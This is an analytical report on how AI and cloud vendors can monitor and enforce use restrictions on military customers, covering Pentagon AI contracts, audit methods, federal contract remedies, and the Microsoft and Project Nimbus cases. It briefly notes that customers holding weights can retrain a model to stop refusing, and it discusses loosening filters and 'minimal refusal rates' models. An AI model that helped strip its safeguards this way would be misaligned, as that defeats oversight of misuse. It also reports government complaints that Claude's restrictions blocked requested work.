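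When a lab's model runs on another company's cloud, the host is better placed than the lab to notice misuse. Press reports prompted Microsoft, for example, to check its own business records, where it found evidence of misuse by an Israeli military unit. A lab that sells through a host would need the host to promise to check for misuse and report what it finds, but the host may not want to police its own customer.

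What a vendor can learn varies most on classified networks. These have no ordinary connection to the internet, so a filter's alert stays inside the network, where only people with clearance and a need to know may read it. An engineer who reads an alert can't describe it to the company's general counsel unless the general counsel is also cleared for it. A vendor has to arrange clearances for its lawyers before signing, because the department will have little reason to clear them once there is a dispute. More vendors now face this problem. Setty (2026), in *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*, reported that the May agreements let Nvidia, Google and SpaceX bring their systems into the department's own classified networks.

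If the customer has the weights, the vendor can't see how the model is used. The vendor also can't rely on the model's training to prevent forbidden uses, because the customer can retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests without the vendor finding out.

### How much OpenAI can verify

OpenAI says it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines because it runs and updates its own classifiers and keeps cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". If this is accurate, OpenAI sees far more than Anthropic did. Jessica Tillipman suggests that OpenAI's control of the deployment may constrain the Pentagon more than the clauses Anthropic wanted would have.

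Most of this account rests on OpenAI's own description of its safeguards. The contract excerpts it published mention only "well-established safety and oversight protocols". They include no right to read logs and don't mention classifiers. The government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment, which may contain such terms. Without them, OpenAI's control would only be part of the current setup, and the department could ask to change it when the contract comes up for renewal.

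The Intercept has quoted from one clause about staff. Under it, OpenAI will place engineers inside the military to help government employees set up and use the system, and these engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. They may well notice a forbidden use, but nothing in the quoted text requires them to look for one, and their job is to make the system useful to the officers around them. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report certain abuses connected with a defense contract to an inspector general or to Congress, but the breach of a vendor's use restriction may not count as such an abuse.

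OpenAI's claim that it can verify compliance with its red lines also seems too strong for weapons. Suppose its model ranks forty vehicles as possible targets. OpenAI could see the ranking, but the records of whether an officer examined each vehicle before a drone fired would be in another system. A classifier can flag the ranking, but someone in the department would have to tell OpenAI whether the officer examined the vehicles.

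### When the customer can change the filters

Google is in a weaker position because it reportedly has to help adjust its filters on request. The eWeek article *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* predicted that this clause would draw scrutiny from civil liberties advocates and Google's staff.

A filter blocks a request and also records that someone made it. If the department can have a surveillance filter loosened, Google may lose both the block and the record. The department's request to loosen the filter would itself be a clue to possible forbidden use, so a vendor that agrees to loosen filters on request should at least require each request in writing, with a reason and an end date.

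The government has a good reason to want adjustable filters. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, the model declined. That refusal is sensible for a public product, but it makes the model useless to an air force for this task. The appeals court also noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.

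A contract can address that complaint by letting the department turn off the blocking but not the recording. Claude Gov's monitor already worked roughly this way, since it scored prompts but could not interfere. However, no one outside the chain of command read the results.

Amendment P00003 raises a similar issue. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", wording that OpenAI says it rejected. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that "stray voltage or wires crossing" might explain why the government released the amendment. He promised The Intercept a full account, then stopped replying. The final classified agreement has a section with the same heading on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted its text, so outsiders can't check whether the definition changed.

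Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, reads the phrase as "likely referring to little or no safeguards". That may go too far, because OpenAI could keep its classifiers running on a model that almost never refuses. But it would lose most of the refusals, which are often the first sign that a user is trying something unusual.

### The government's objection to outside visibility

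The Pentagon objects to vendor monitoring partly because it fears losing control. Michael wrote in his memo that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that this party could disable the model during an operation. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had live access but still argued that the company could tamper with new versions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes a filing that warned of manipulated models on classified systems. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the military needs "full access" to models in its sensitive systems and that operational control does not belong to "a tech company".

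The risk that a vendor could stop an operation is a reason to deny it an off switch, but not to deny it information. A vendor that can read logs but not change the system cannot stop an operation.

The stronger objection is that usage logs would expose military secrets. A log of prompts would show which people and places interest the military, and even an hourly count of prompts could reveal that an attack was coming. A vendor that held this data would become another target for foreign spies. The department does share some secrets with the labs. According to The Intercept, its 2025 agreements with all four allow for "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". But the department can leave details out of a briefing that a complete log would include.

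Live monitoring by the vendor therefore does not meet the objection. Having cleared staff do the monitoring inside the network meets it only in part. The alternatives below keep the records with the government or with people it has cleared.

### Who else could check

The Pentagon's inspector general is probably the easiest check for the department to accept, because the office's investigators hold clearances and the records never leave the government. With full access, they could establish who ran a query, on whose data and under whose orders. But the secretary of defense can legally stop an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters, although Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. The office has no duty to tell a vendor what it finds, but a contract could require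 the department to refer the vendor's complaints to the inspector general and pass back an unclassified answer.

Committees of Congress can also see classified material, and they can demand records that a vendor can't. But they are more likely to look for illegal programs than for breaches of a company's contract, and they depend heavily on what the department tells them. The six letters Hegseth sent to notify several committees of Anthropic's designation were identical and left out the discussion of milder alternatives that the statute requires, the Northern District of California found. A committee would learn little about misuse from such letters. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, Axios reported. That could catch an unreliable model, but it can't reveal what users ask the model to do a year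 later. The same is true of the tests that the Pentagon and cloud providers already run on each new version of Claude.

An outside auditor with a security clearance comes closest to giving a vendor the information it needs. The auditor would read a sample of the logs inside the secure facility and report only whether the department had complied with each restriction. There is a precedent for this, since accounting firms with cleared staff already audit the finances of American intelligence agencies.

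An auditor's chance of finding a violation depends on how common violations are and how the sample is chosen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a command runs 2 million tasks a month and the auditor reads 3,000 at random. If 2,000 tasks break the ban, the chance of finding at least one is about 95 percent. If only 20 do, it falls to about 3 percent. But if the monitor's risk scores place all 20 among the riskiest 20,000 tasks, and the auditor draws the sample from those, the chance rises to about 96 percent. The scores that Anthropic could not read would therefore be valuable to an auditor, provided the monitor is reasonably good at spotting that kind of violation.

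The auditor also has to know that nobody has edited the logs. A standard technique is to compute a hash of a file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the file. The department would hash each day's log together with the previous day's hash, so that nobody could remove a day unnoticed, and deposit the hashes with someone it doesn't control. The hashes reveal nothing about the prompts. Years later, an auditor or a judge could recompute them and compare them with the deposited ones to see whether the logs were intact.

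Sealing a log this way preserves evidence, but it doesn't alert anyone to a violation or prove that the log is complete. An office could run the model with the logging turned off, or use a copy on another machine. Security officers may also refuse to let unreadable strings leave a classified network, since a string could hide a message. The department could instead deposit the strings within classified systems, with a court's security staff or the inspector general.

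Certification by a named official is the easiest check to carry out and discloses the least. The official would sign an unclassified statement, perhaps every six months, saying that after a reasonable inquiry he or she knows of no use that breaks the restrictions. The vendor learns only what the official finds and is willing to report, so the contract should specify the inquiry, including which logs the official's staff must search. A knowingly false statement could be a crime, but the Justice Department would have to prosecute, and James Clapper faced no charges over his 2013 answer to Senator Wyden. The main value of certification is that it makes somebody check for forbidden uses regularly. A missing certificate also gives the vendor a reason to call for an audit without anyone having disclosed a secret.

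## What can a vendor do when the government breaks a restriction?

Suppose a cleared auditor reports that the Army security office in Oklahoma ran the mosque query and that the vendor's contract plainly banned it. The vendor can complain and then claim money. Under most federal contracts, though, it can't get a court to order the Army to stop, and it has to keep the service running during the dispute.

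### From a letter to a lawsuit

The vendor would start by writing to the contracting officer to identify the restriction and the use that broke it, and to ask the agency to stop. If the vendor knows about a breach and keeps performing without objecting, a judge may later find that it waived the breach. The letter also has a fair chance of working, because the contracting officer may not have known what the agency's security office was doing.

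If the Army refuses, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 sets the next steps. The vendor submits a formal claim to the same contracting officer, who works for the agency accused of the breach. Claims above $100,000 need a signed certification of good faith. The officer has 60 days to decide or, for those larger claims, to set a date for a decision. If the officer doesn't decide in time, the claim counts as denied. The vendor then has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or twelve months to sue in the US Court of Federal Claims, a Washington court that hears money claims against the government. The Federal Circuit hears appeals from both.

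A lab that sold through a cloud host or a prime contractor has more difficulty bringing a claim, because the Act gives these rights to the "contractor". The lab usually has to persuade the prime to bring the claim for it. In *Avue Technologies v. HHS* (2024), the Federal Circuit let a software company that had sold through a reseller at least argue to a board that its license made it a party to a federal contract. The July 2026 text of the standard clauses from GSA (2026) helps that argument by treating the license as "part of a contract between the commercial supplier and the U.S. Government".

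### Why the remedy is money, and not much of it

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Tucker Act of 1887 gives consent for contract claims, but courts have read it as consent to pay damages, so the Court of Federal Claims generally can't order an agency to keep a promise. If a vendor asks a district court for an injunction instead, the court will say that the Tucker Act sends contract claims to the Court of Federal Claims. Anthropic could get a ruling in California because it sued over retaliation and the limits of a statute, not over a breach of its contract. Under GSA's clauses, a vendor may get an injunction against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for one.

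The vendor can also ask for an interpretation of the contract. Procurement rules count this request as a claim, and a board or the court can sometimes rule on what a term means without awarding money. A ruling that the ban covers the mosque query would be useful because most agencies would follow it. But it might come years later, and judges can decline to rule if damages would settle the matter.

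Damages are a poor remedy for a forbidden use. They are meant to put the vendor in the position it would have been in if the Army had kept its promise. If the Army paid $3 in usage fees for the mosque query, keeping its promise would have left the vendor $3 poorer. The harm to the people on the list isn't the vendor's loss. The vendor may have lost customers abroad or engineers who quit in protest, but courts tend to reject such losses as too remote or speculative.

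The contract may limit the claim further. The OpenAI services agreement that GSA approved for federal customers on April 30, 2026 generally excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. It makes an exception when the customer breaks the use restrictions, so OpenAI could at least seek those losses. A separate clause caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions that include willful misconduct.

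### Who may end the contract

The government can end an ordinary contract "for convenience", meaning at any time, even if the vendor hasn't breached it. It pays for the work done and reasonable closing costs, but not for the profits the vendor expected. The practice grew out of the government's need to cancel wartime orders once the fighting stopped. A department can use this right to drop a vendor whose complaints it finds tiresome. Vendors have no matching right, and usually can't leave even if they find the department's conduct intolerable.

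The standard disputes clause also requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is resolved. In a notice on GovInfo, GSA cited this duty as its reason for overriding vendors' own termination clauses, which might let a company end a contract over an alleged breach. GSA attributed the duty to the Contract Disputes Act, but the Act only allows agencies to write it into their contracts. The standard clause covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which in procurement law means disputes for which another clause already offers relief.

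A complaint that the Army broke a use restriction may fall outside the disputes during which a vendor must keep working, if the contract gives no remedy for it. The ordinary rule of contract law would then apply, and the vendor could stop work if the breach was material. In *Malone v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit excused a painting contractor who had stopped work after a contracting officer misled him about the required standard. But if a judge later finds that the breach was not material, the vendor has itself defaulted, and the agency can charge it the extra cost of a replacement. Few general counsels would take that risk in a dispute over the meaning of a term like "surveillance".

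GSA's terms remove even this option. A supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights except as the contract allows, and a supplier that believes the agency is in breach must keep performing while it pursues its claim. If the Army broke a contract with these terms, a vendor that responded by cutting off access would also be in breach.

Asked what happens if the government violates the terms of their Pentagon deal, OpenAI answered, "As with any contract, we could terminate it". That isn't true of its GSA-approved agreement, which gives OpenAI no right to terminate over a forbidden use. The termination section sends every alleged breach by a federal customer to the disputes process, and OpenAI has to continue the service and comply with the contracting officer's decisions in the meantime. It may suspend service only if the law requires it or to deal with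 a "Security Emergency", a phrase that suggests an attack on the system more than a forbidden query. It may end the agreement over an infringement claim that it can't otherwise fix.

OpenAI's Pentagon deal is an other transaction agreement, though, so the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply by default and the parties can agree to let the vendor leave. A model agreement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has long let either side leave after consultation if it reasonably concludes that the project won't produce benefits worth the cost. OpenAI may well have the right to leave that it claims, but the sections that would show whether it does are secret, and the phrase "as with any contract" isn't evidence that it does.

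OpenAI also has a simpler option, which is to refuse another extension of the agreement. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists the agreement as running until June 15, 2027, after a one-year extension. It lists a potential value of just under $2 million, against the $200 million that the Pentagon announced. If the lower figure is complete, which is doubtful for an agreement that now covers classified work, leaving would cost OpenAI less than the announced figure suggests.

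A power to block individual uses would be more practical than a power to terminate the contract, since the vendor could use it without losing the customer. But as Tillipman pointed out in Washington Technology, it is unclear from OpenAI's published terms whether its filters may block a lawful use.

### License conditions and the Navy's 429,000 copies

A vendor can also turn to copyright law if its customer copies its software. A license is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe, such as installing a program. If the buyer gets permission and separately promises not to use the program for surveillance, using it for surveillance breaks the promise, but the buyer still has permission to copy the program. Lawyers call this kind of promise a covenant. If the permission depends on a term, that term is a license condition, and copying in breach of it is unlicensed. Courts presume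 a term is a covenant unless the parties plainly meant otherwise.

If the US government breaks a license condition, the vendor can bring a copyright infringement claim under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), even without a direct contract with the agency. The vendor can't get an injunction, because the statute makes a suit for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims the only remedy.

The leading example involves Bitmanagement, a small German company whose program, BS Contact Geo, displays terrain and buildings in three dimensions. The Navy wanted it for a virtual model of its bases, and between 2006 and 2012 it bought 119 copies through a reseller for $36,480. At first each license covered one computer, which didn't suit the Navy well, so the two sides settled on a different plan by email. The Navy could install the program widely, and a tracking program called Flexera would limit the number of people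 using it at once to the number of licenses. Flexera would also show how many more licenses the Navy should buy. Bitmanagement and the Navy exchanged drafts of an agreement but never signed one.

In July 2013 the Navy began putting the program on its main network, where it eventually reached more than 429,000 computers. Each copy included a desktop program and a browser plugin, and Flexera never tracked the plugin. The Navy bought no more licenses. Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and lost in the Court of Federal Claims. The court found that the company had known about the plan and encouraged it, and had therefore given the Navy an implied license.

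On appeal, the Federal Circuit held in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021) that the Navy had an implied license to copy the software, but that tracking was a condition of it. The court saw no other sensible explanation for Bitmanagement letting the Navy copy its product for free, since without a count the Navy had no reason to buy more. The government argued that Bitmanagement had supplied a file that didn't work with Flexera, but the court answered that only the Navy could check this before it made the copies. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the court looked to emails partly because the sale went through a reseller, which left Bitmanagement with no express agreement with the government.

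Bitmanagement then asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85.9 million. The trial court instead based damages on the license the two sides would have negotiated in 2013. It counted 597 people who had used the program, at $200 each, and added 100 floating licenses at $350 each, for a total of $154,400, or about 36 cents a copy. The Federal Circuit upheld the figure in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025). The case took more than eight years in court and two rounds of appeals (Wilson, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*, 2025).

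Bitmanagement won on liability because the condition left little to interpret. It required Flexera to track the copies, and both sides agreed that Flexera hadn't tracked the plugin. The award did little to deter anyone because, apart from an added sum for delay, the Navy paid roughly what it would have paid if it had asked first. The statute allows no punitive damages. In reconstructing the bargain, the trial court also considered Bitmanagement's poor finances and the Navy's stronger position, so a weak vendor can expect a low price. The count of users was partly an estimate, because the Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years and the court used the higher year's figure, 224, for the missing one.

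A use restriction would be harder to price this way. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance, and a judge could take that as a sign that it would have charged an enormous price for permission. But the Federal Circuit looks for fair market value, and the government would point out that Google and OpenAI granted "any lawful use" without a visible surcharge.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about bots in World of Warcraft, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't turn conduct into copyright infringement just by prohibiting it in a license condition. The breach has to involve a right that copyright protects, such as copying. The requirement to use Flexera met that standard because it governed how the Navy could make copies. A ban on surveillance mostly concerns what someone does with a copy afterwards, so violating it may not be infringement.

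A vendor whose model runs on the government's own machines might do better with a license condition that requires usage logging than with one that forbids surveillance. The license could allow installation only on machines where the usage log is running. A judge could check that, and it is close to the condition in Bitmanagement's license. Copyright protects the software around a model, but whether it protects the weights is unsettled. In the vendor's own cloud, the customer typically copies nothing, so this approach adds little.

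### Cases that courts won't decide

Secrecy can end a suit before a judge considers the breach. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court dismissed a claim for a Civil War spy's pay because the case would have exposed a secret contract. The Pentagon has announced its AI agreements, so that rule probably doesn't cover them, but the government can still withhold particular evidence as state secrets.

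State secrets may keep a court from resolving a contract dispute, as *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) shows. The Navy had canceled a stealth aircraft and wanted $1.35 billion back. The contractors argued that the government had withheld secrets they needed, and they sought another $1.2 billion. The Supreme Court held that if state secrets prevent judges from deciding such a defense, they should leave the parties where they were on the day they went to court. By that logic, a court would leave a vendor still serving the Army in that position, and would do the same for a vendor that had already suspended service. This is a good reason for a vendor to value a right to suspend service over a right to sue. Secrecy does not always prevent a ruling, however, because the boards of contract appeals and the Court of Federal Claims can handle classified evidence.

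The government may also argue that it broke the promise as a sovereign, not as a customer. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the United States isn't liable as a contractor for public and general acts that happen to disrupt a contract. After the September 11 attacks, the Army shut a builder out of part of Fort Benning for weeks while Rangers prepared to deploy. In *Conner Brothers v. Geren* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the Army didn't have to pay for the delay. The doctrine still comes up often enough that *Surfin' CDA*, Daniels and Sherwood's review of contract rulings from late 2024, has a section on it.

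Suppose the president responds to an attack by ordering every agency to search commercial location data. The Army would call that a sovereign act. The vendor could answer that the order didn't require the Army to use this model, so the Army could have obeyed it without breaking the restriction. That answer seems strong for most orders, but weaker if the order names the product or nothing else can do the job in time.

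The fourteen people on the Army's list have the most at stake but the least chance of enforcing the contract, because they didn't sign it. An outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give that person enforceable rights, and courts apply this rule strictly to government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county that ran health clinics enforce drug price agreements between manufacturers and the government, even though the agreements were meant to lower the prices such clinics paid.

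The fourteen could sue the Army under the Fourth Amendment instead, but they would have to show that the Army had searched their records. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers sued over surveillance they had good reason to suspect. They lost because they couldn't prove it was happening or about to happen. The vendor might know that the list exists, but it can't tell the fourteen if the work is classified.

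### Terms that would give a vendor more

A vendor can bargain for better remedies before it signs. Federal rules limit each of the usual options but don't completely prohibit any of them.

| Option | How it would work in the Army case | What federal rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Right to suspend | The vendor cuts off the security office until the Army deletes the list | Allowed under GSA terms if the contract itself grants it |
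| Automatic expiry | The license lapses if the Army misses a compliance certificate | No general ban, but an agency would have to accept it in the contract |
| Short term | The vendor declines to renew at the end of the year | Easy, as long as the government holds no options to extend |
| Agreed damages | The Army owes a fixed sum for each breach | Risky unless the sum is capped and funded in advance |
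| Cleared arbiter | A retired judge with a clearance reads the logs and rules | Nonbinding findings are allowed; binding ones need prior agency guidance |

The right to suspend service is the most useful remedy and the hardest to get. GSA bars unilateral suspension "except as allowed by this contract", so the vendor needs the right in the negotiated order, not only in its standard license. OpenAI's security exception shows that GSA will accept some suspension rights. Because the Pentagon fears losing a system in the middle of an operation, the right could apply only to the office that broke the restriction, require several days' notice and exempt operations already under way.

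Automatic expiry avoids an argument over whether the vendor acted unilaterally, because the permission ends on its own. It works badly if the trigger is "mass surveillance", because the two sides will disagree about whether the license still exists. A missing certificate is a better trigger, because neither side can dispute that it hasn't arrived. The department's lawyers would reasonably ask for a grace period, so that a clerical error doesn't cut off a command's access.

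A short contract term may not let the vendor leave early if the government has options to extend it. Under a one-year contract with four option years, the government alone normally decides whether to extend, so the vendor may have committed itself for five years. GSA's ban on automatic renewal doesn't hurt a vendor that wants a chance to leave. But the vendor still has to wait for the end date, and by then the agency may have built so much around the model that stopping would be painful for both sides.

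A contract can set damages in advance when the loss is hard to estimate and the sum is a reasonable forecast, and a forbidden use fits that description quite well. But GSA strikes out license terms that would make the government pay penalties or other sums in violation of the Anti-Deficiency Act, so the contract would need a fixed ceiling and money set aside to cover it. GSA's terms do allow a vendor to audit a customer's compliance at its own expense and send an invoice for what it finds, though they suit unpaid licenses better than surveillance. Setting a price for each breach also carries the risk that a large department might just pay it.

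An arbiter with a security clearance could determine within days whether the government broke a restriction. GSA rules out binding arbitration unless agency guidance authorizes it, and a 1996 statute requires an agency head to consult the attorney general before issuing that guidance. The statute covers federal agencies, so it probably applies to other transaction agreements too. The parties can still ask the arbiter for a nonbinding finding and agree that the vendor may suspend service only if the arbiter finds a violation. The Army could then challenge the suspension before a judge, but the security office would have to work without the model in the meantime.

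## What happened when cloud providers limited what governments could do?

In September 2025, Microsoft switched off part of its service to Israel's Ministry of Defense over a suspected breach of Microsoft's terms. GSA's terms would normally forbid a provider from doing this to an American agency. Google and Amazon also sell cloud services to the Israeli government, and in 2021 they reportedly signed a contract that bars them from cutting off service in this way.

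### How Microsoft learned about the phone calls

The ministry bought Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, on the company's standard commercial terms, which include an acceptable use policy and a code of conduct for AI. In May 2025, after press reports and complaints from staff about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported that a first review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms. For the review, the company had interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and hired an outside firm. It acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

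Less than three months later, on August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. That is enough space for about 200 million hours of audio, but the reporters couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

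Microsoft then announced that its standard terms prohibit this kind of storage, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft promises not to look at customers' content in such a review, so the investigators relied on the company's own financial records, documents and messages. They found evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services that supported parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, an email to staff on September 25. He wrote that some of its sources had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

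Microsoft's records alone would probably not have exposed the breach, because a large storage bill looks much the same whether the files are phone calls or satellite images. The reporters told the company which unit to look at, in which country, and what to look for, and it could then check whether its records matched.

Customer privacy doesn't fully explain why the May review found nothing. Some of the leaked documents were years old by then, and they described daily contact between Microsoft engineers and Unit 8200 as they built the unit a separate area within Azure. One intelligence source said staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to learn exactly what the files were, but had heard about audio and a shortage of space, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out." Microsoft says its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it never knew of any surveillance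 of civilians. If employees did figure it out, the denial can be true only if they never told headquarters.

### What Microsoft cut off, and what it kept selling

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but has not published a list of them. It still sells the ministry software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation, and it still helps protect Israel's networks from attack.

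Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft cut off its access. Reporting excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* indicates that the unit took them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before the cutoff. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli army did not respond to questions about this. In an earlier statement to +972 Magazine, the army denied that Microsoft ever helped it store or process data, which is hard to reconcile with what Covington found.

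Recordings are easy to move. Even the full 11,500 terabytes would take only about eleven days to transfer over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. By withdrawing the service, Microsoft ended its part in the project and may have deprived the unit of some AI tools, but it probably didn't end the surveillance. Withdrawing service is therefore a limited remedy when a competitor is willing to take the customer.

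Pressure on Microsoft continued after the cutoff. In December 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). On May 7, 2026, EFF, Amnesty International and three other groups asked the company to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Reports followed that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli subsidiary.

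In June 2026 Microsoft closed the matter with its short *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left Covington's findings unchanged. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but it hasn't disclosed the ministry's answer. The Decoder complained in *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* that nobody had ever examined the data's contents and that the document omitted the staff departures in Israel.

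The summary also said that Microsoft will review national security contracts more closely before signing them, and again when circumstances change. It will tighten its oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, and it has opened a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. The tighter oversight and the reporting channel seem the most useful changes, because they address the gap between what people in Israel may have guessed and what headquarters knew. A clearance can widen that gap, since secrecy law may forbid employees to pass on what they have learned. Anonymous reporting helps only if an employee knows something, is free to report it and wants to.

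### Project Nimbus

Israel chose Amazon and Google in April 2021 to provide cloud services for its public sector and military. They beat Microsoft, Oracle and IBM to the contract, which is worth more than $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021). The first term is seven years. Israel can extend the contract to as many as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away," according to an internal Google report.

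Israel has published some of the terms. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a 63-page overview on the government's contracting portal. Under it, the only terms that apply are "Adjusted Terms of Service", which the government has modified, and the government "may make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalogs. The adjusted terms are confidential. A separate document on third-party software sold through Nimbus rules out restrictions of any kind, "including 'permitted use' rules."

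The evidence for the bar on suspending service comes from leaked Finance Ministry documents that the Guardian obtained, including a finalized version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which carries the Guardian's joint investigation with +972 and Local Call, reported that Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or their policies later change. A company that restricted that use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The reporters quote the broad permission for Israel to put "any content data they wish" in the cloud but paraphrase the bar on suspension, so its exact wording and any exceptions are unknown.

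There is other evidence that the companies cannot end the service. When reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer in 2021 whether they ever could, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." The evidence is much weaker that Google and Amazon won partly because they accepted these conditions and Microsoft did not. That claim is plausible, but the report gives no document for it. No one outside Israel and Amazon has confirmed that Unit 8200's recordings ended up on Amazon's servers.

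Google's files show that a company lawyer warned executives before the bid that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract". The lawyer added that Israel could change the contract unilaterally, and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired, advised it to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google later offered Israeli state customers its full range of AI tools. The company had estimated that a data center built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from government and private customers.

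Google has said for years that the ministries using Nimbus agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and called the 2025 investigation "yet another attempt to falsely imply otherwise." Amazon said it doesn't discuss customers without their consent and doesn't "have visibility into their workloads." Israel's Finance Ministry would not confirm the details but said both companies are under "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests."

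Google's statement could be literally true, since its internal report indicates that Israel did agree to the acceptable use policy. But the report describes the policy as aimed at things like viruses and sexual imagery, and predicts that any conflict with the government's requirements will be settled "in the way which is the most advantageous to the customer." So the policy may well be part of the contract but forbid little that matters to a military, and Google would have no practical way to enforce the rest.

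### The two contracts compared

| Test | Microsoft and the Israeli ministry | Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Does the restriction reach the actual user? | Yes. The ministry was a direct customer on standard terms | Yes, but through adjusted terms that Israel can change |
| Could an outsider tell whether the user broke it? | Yes in this case, because of its scale | Hardly. The main limit is Israeli law, and the adjusted terms are secret |
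| Can a breach be discovered? | Only after leaks | Hardly. Google expected "very limited visibility" |
| Does a breach have a consequence? | Yes. Microsoft disabled services | Almost none. No suspension and little prospect of damages |

Microsoft's success on the second test depended heavily on the facts of the case. A ban on "mass surveillance of civilians" is as vague as any in the Pentagon contracts, but an archive of millions of people's phone calls falls under it on any reading. The mosque query in Oklahoma would have been much harder to judge. It would also have been much harder to find by checking business records, as Microsoft did, because a single question to an AI model leaves almost no trace in billing records. That method can corroborate a huge project that someone has already described, but it would be close to useless against small queries, which may be the more common way to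 misuse a language model.

The two contracts are more alike than they look in how far the provider can detect prohibited use. Microsoft had no more right than Google to read what its customer stored. Google was also preparing to have a team of security-cleared Israeli employees who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the company. Microsoft now wants to better manage roughly the same situation, but Google agreed to it at the outset.

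The largest difference is in the fourth test, and it comes from the contract. Google and Amazon run the computers, so they could presumably disable an account as easily as Microsoft did. But they would then owe penalties, and according to Google's report, Israeli law and courts have exclusive jurisdiction over the contract.

### Why a buyer bargains this power away in advance

A company that runs shared infrastructure can remotely refuse service to one office without interrupting other customers or having to retrieve anything. The supplier of an installed model can withhold updates, support and the next version, but the customer's copy keeps working, as Claude Gov would have done at the Pentagon. Microsoft sells both cloud services and installed software. If Unit 8200 had kept the recordings in its own building, on servers running Microsoft software, Microsoft would not have had the storage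 records or a service to switch off.

A buyer that dislikes the provider's power can therefore install the product on its own servers. Unit 8200 turned to Azure, according to the sources, because its own servers could not hold the data. A customer that needs a provider's scale has to negotiate a contract that removes the provider's power, and the best time to do so is before signing. Israel had five large companies competing in 2021. Once a government has moved its systems into one company's cloud, leaving is slow and expensive, and the company has much less reason to make concessions.

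Israel's reasons are good. Nimbus is meant to hold the data of its ministries, security services and army, and a state can't let a foreign company decide whether it can use its own tax records or hospital systems. Israeli officials worried that Google or Amazon might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it, whether because of a foreign court order or pressure from employees and shareholders. Those courts, employees and shareholders don't answer to Israeli voters. Any government would have the same worry, and the Pentagon raised a similar one about Anthropic.

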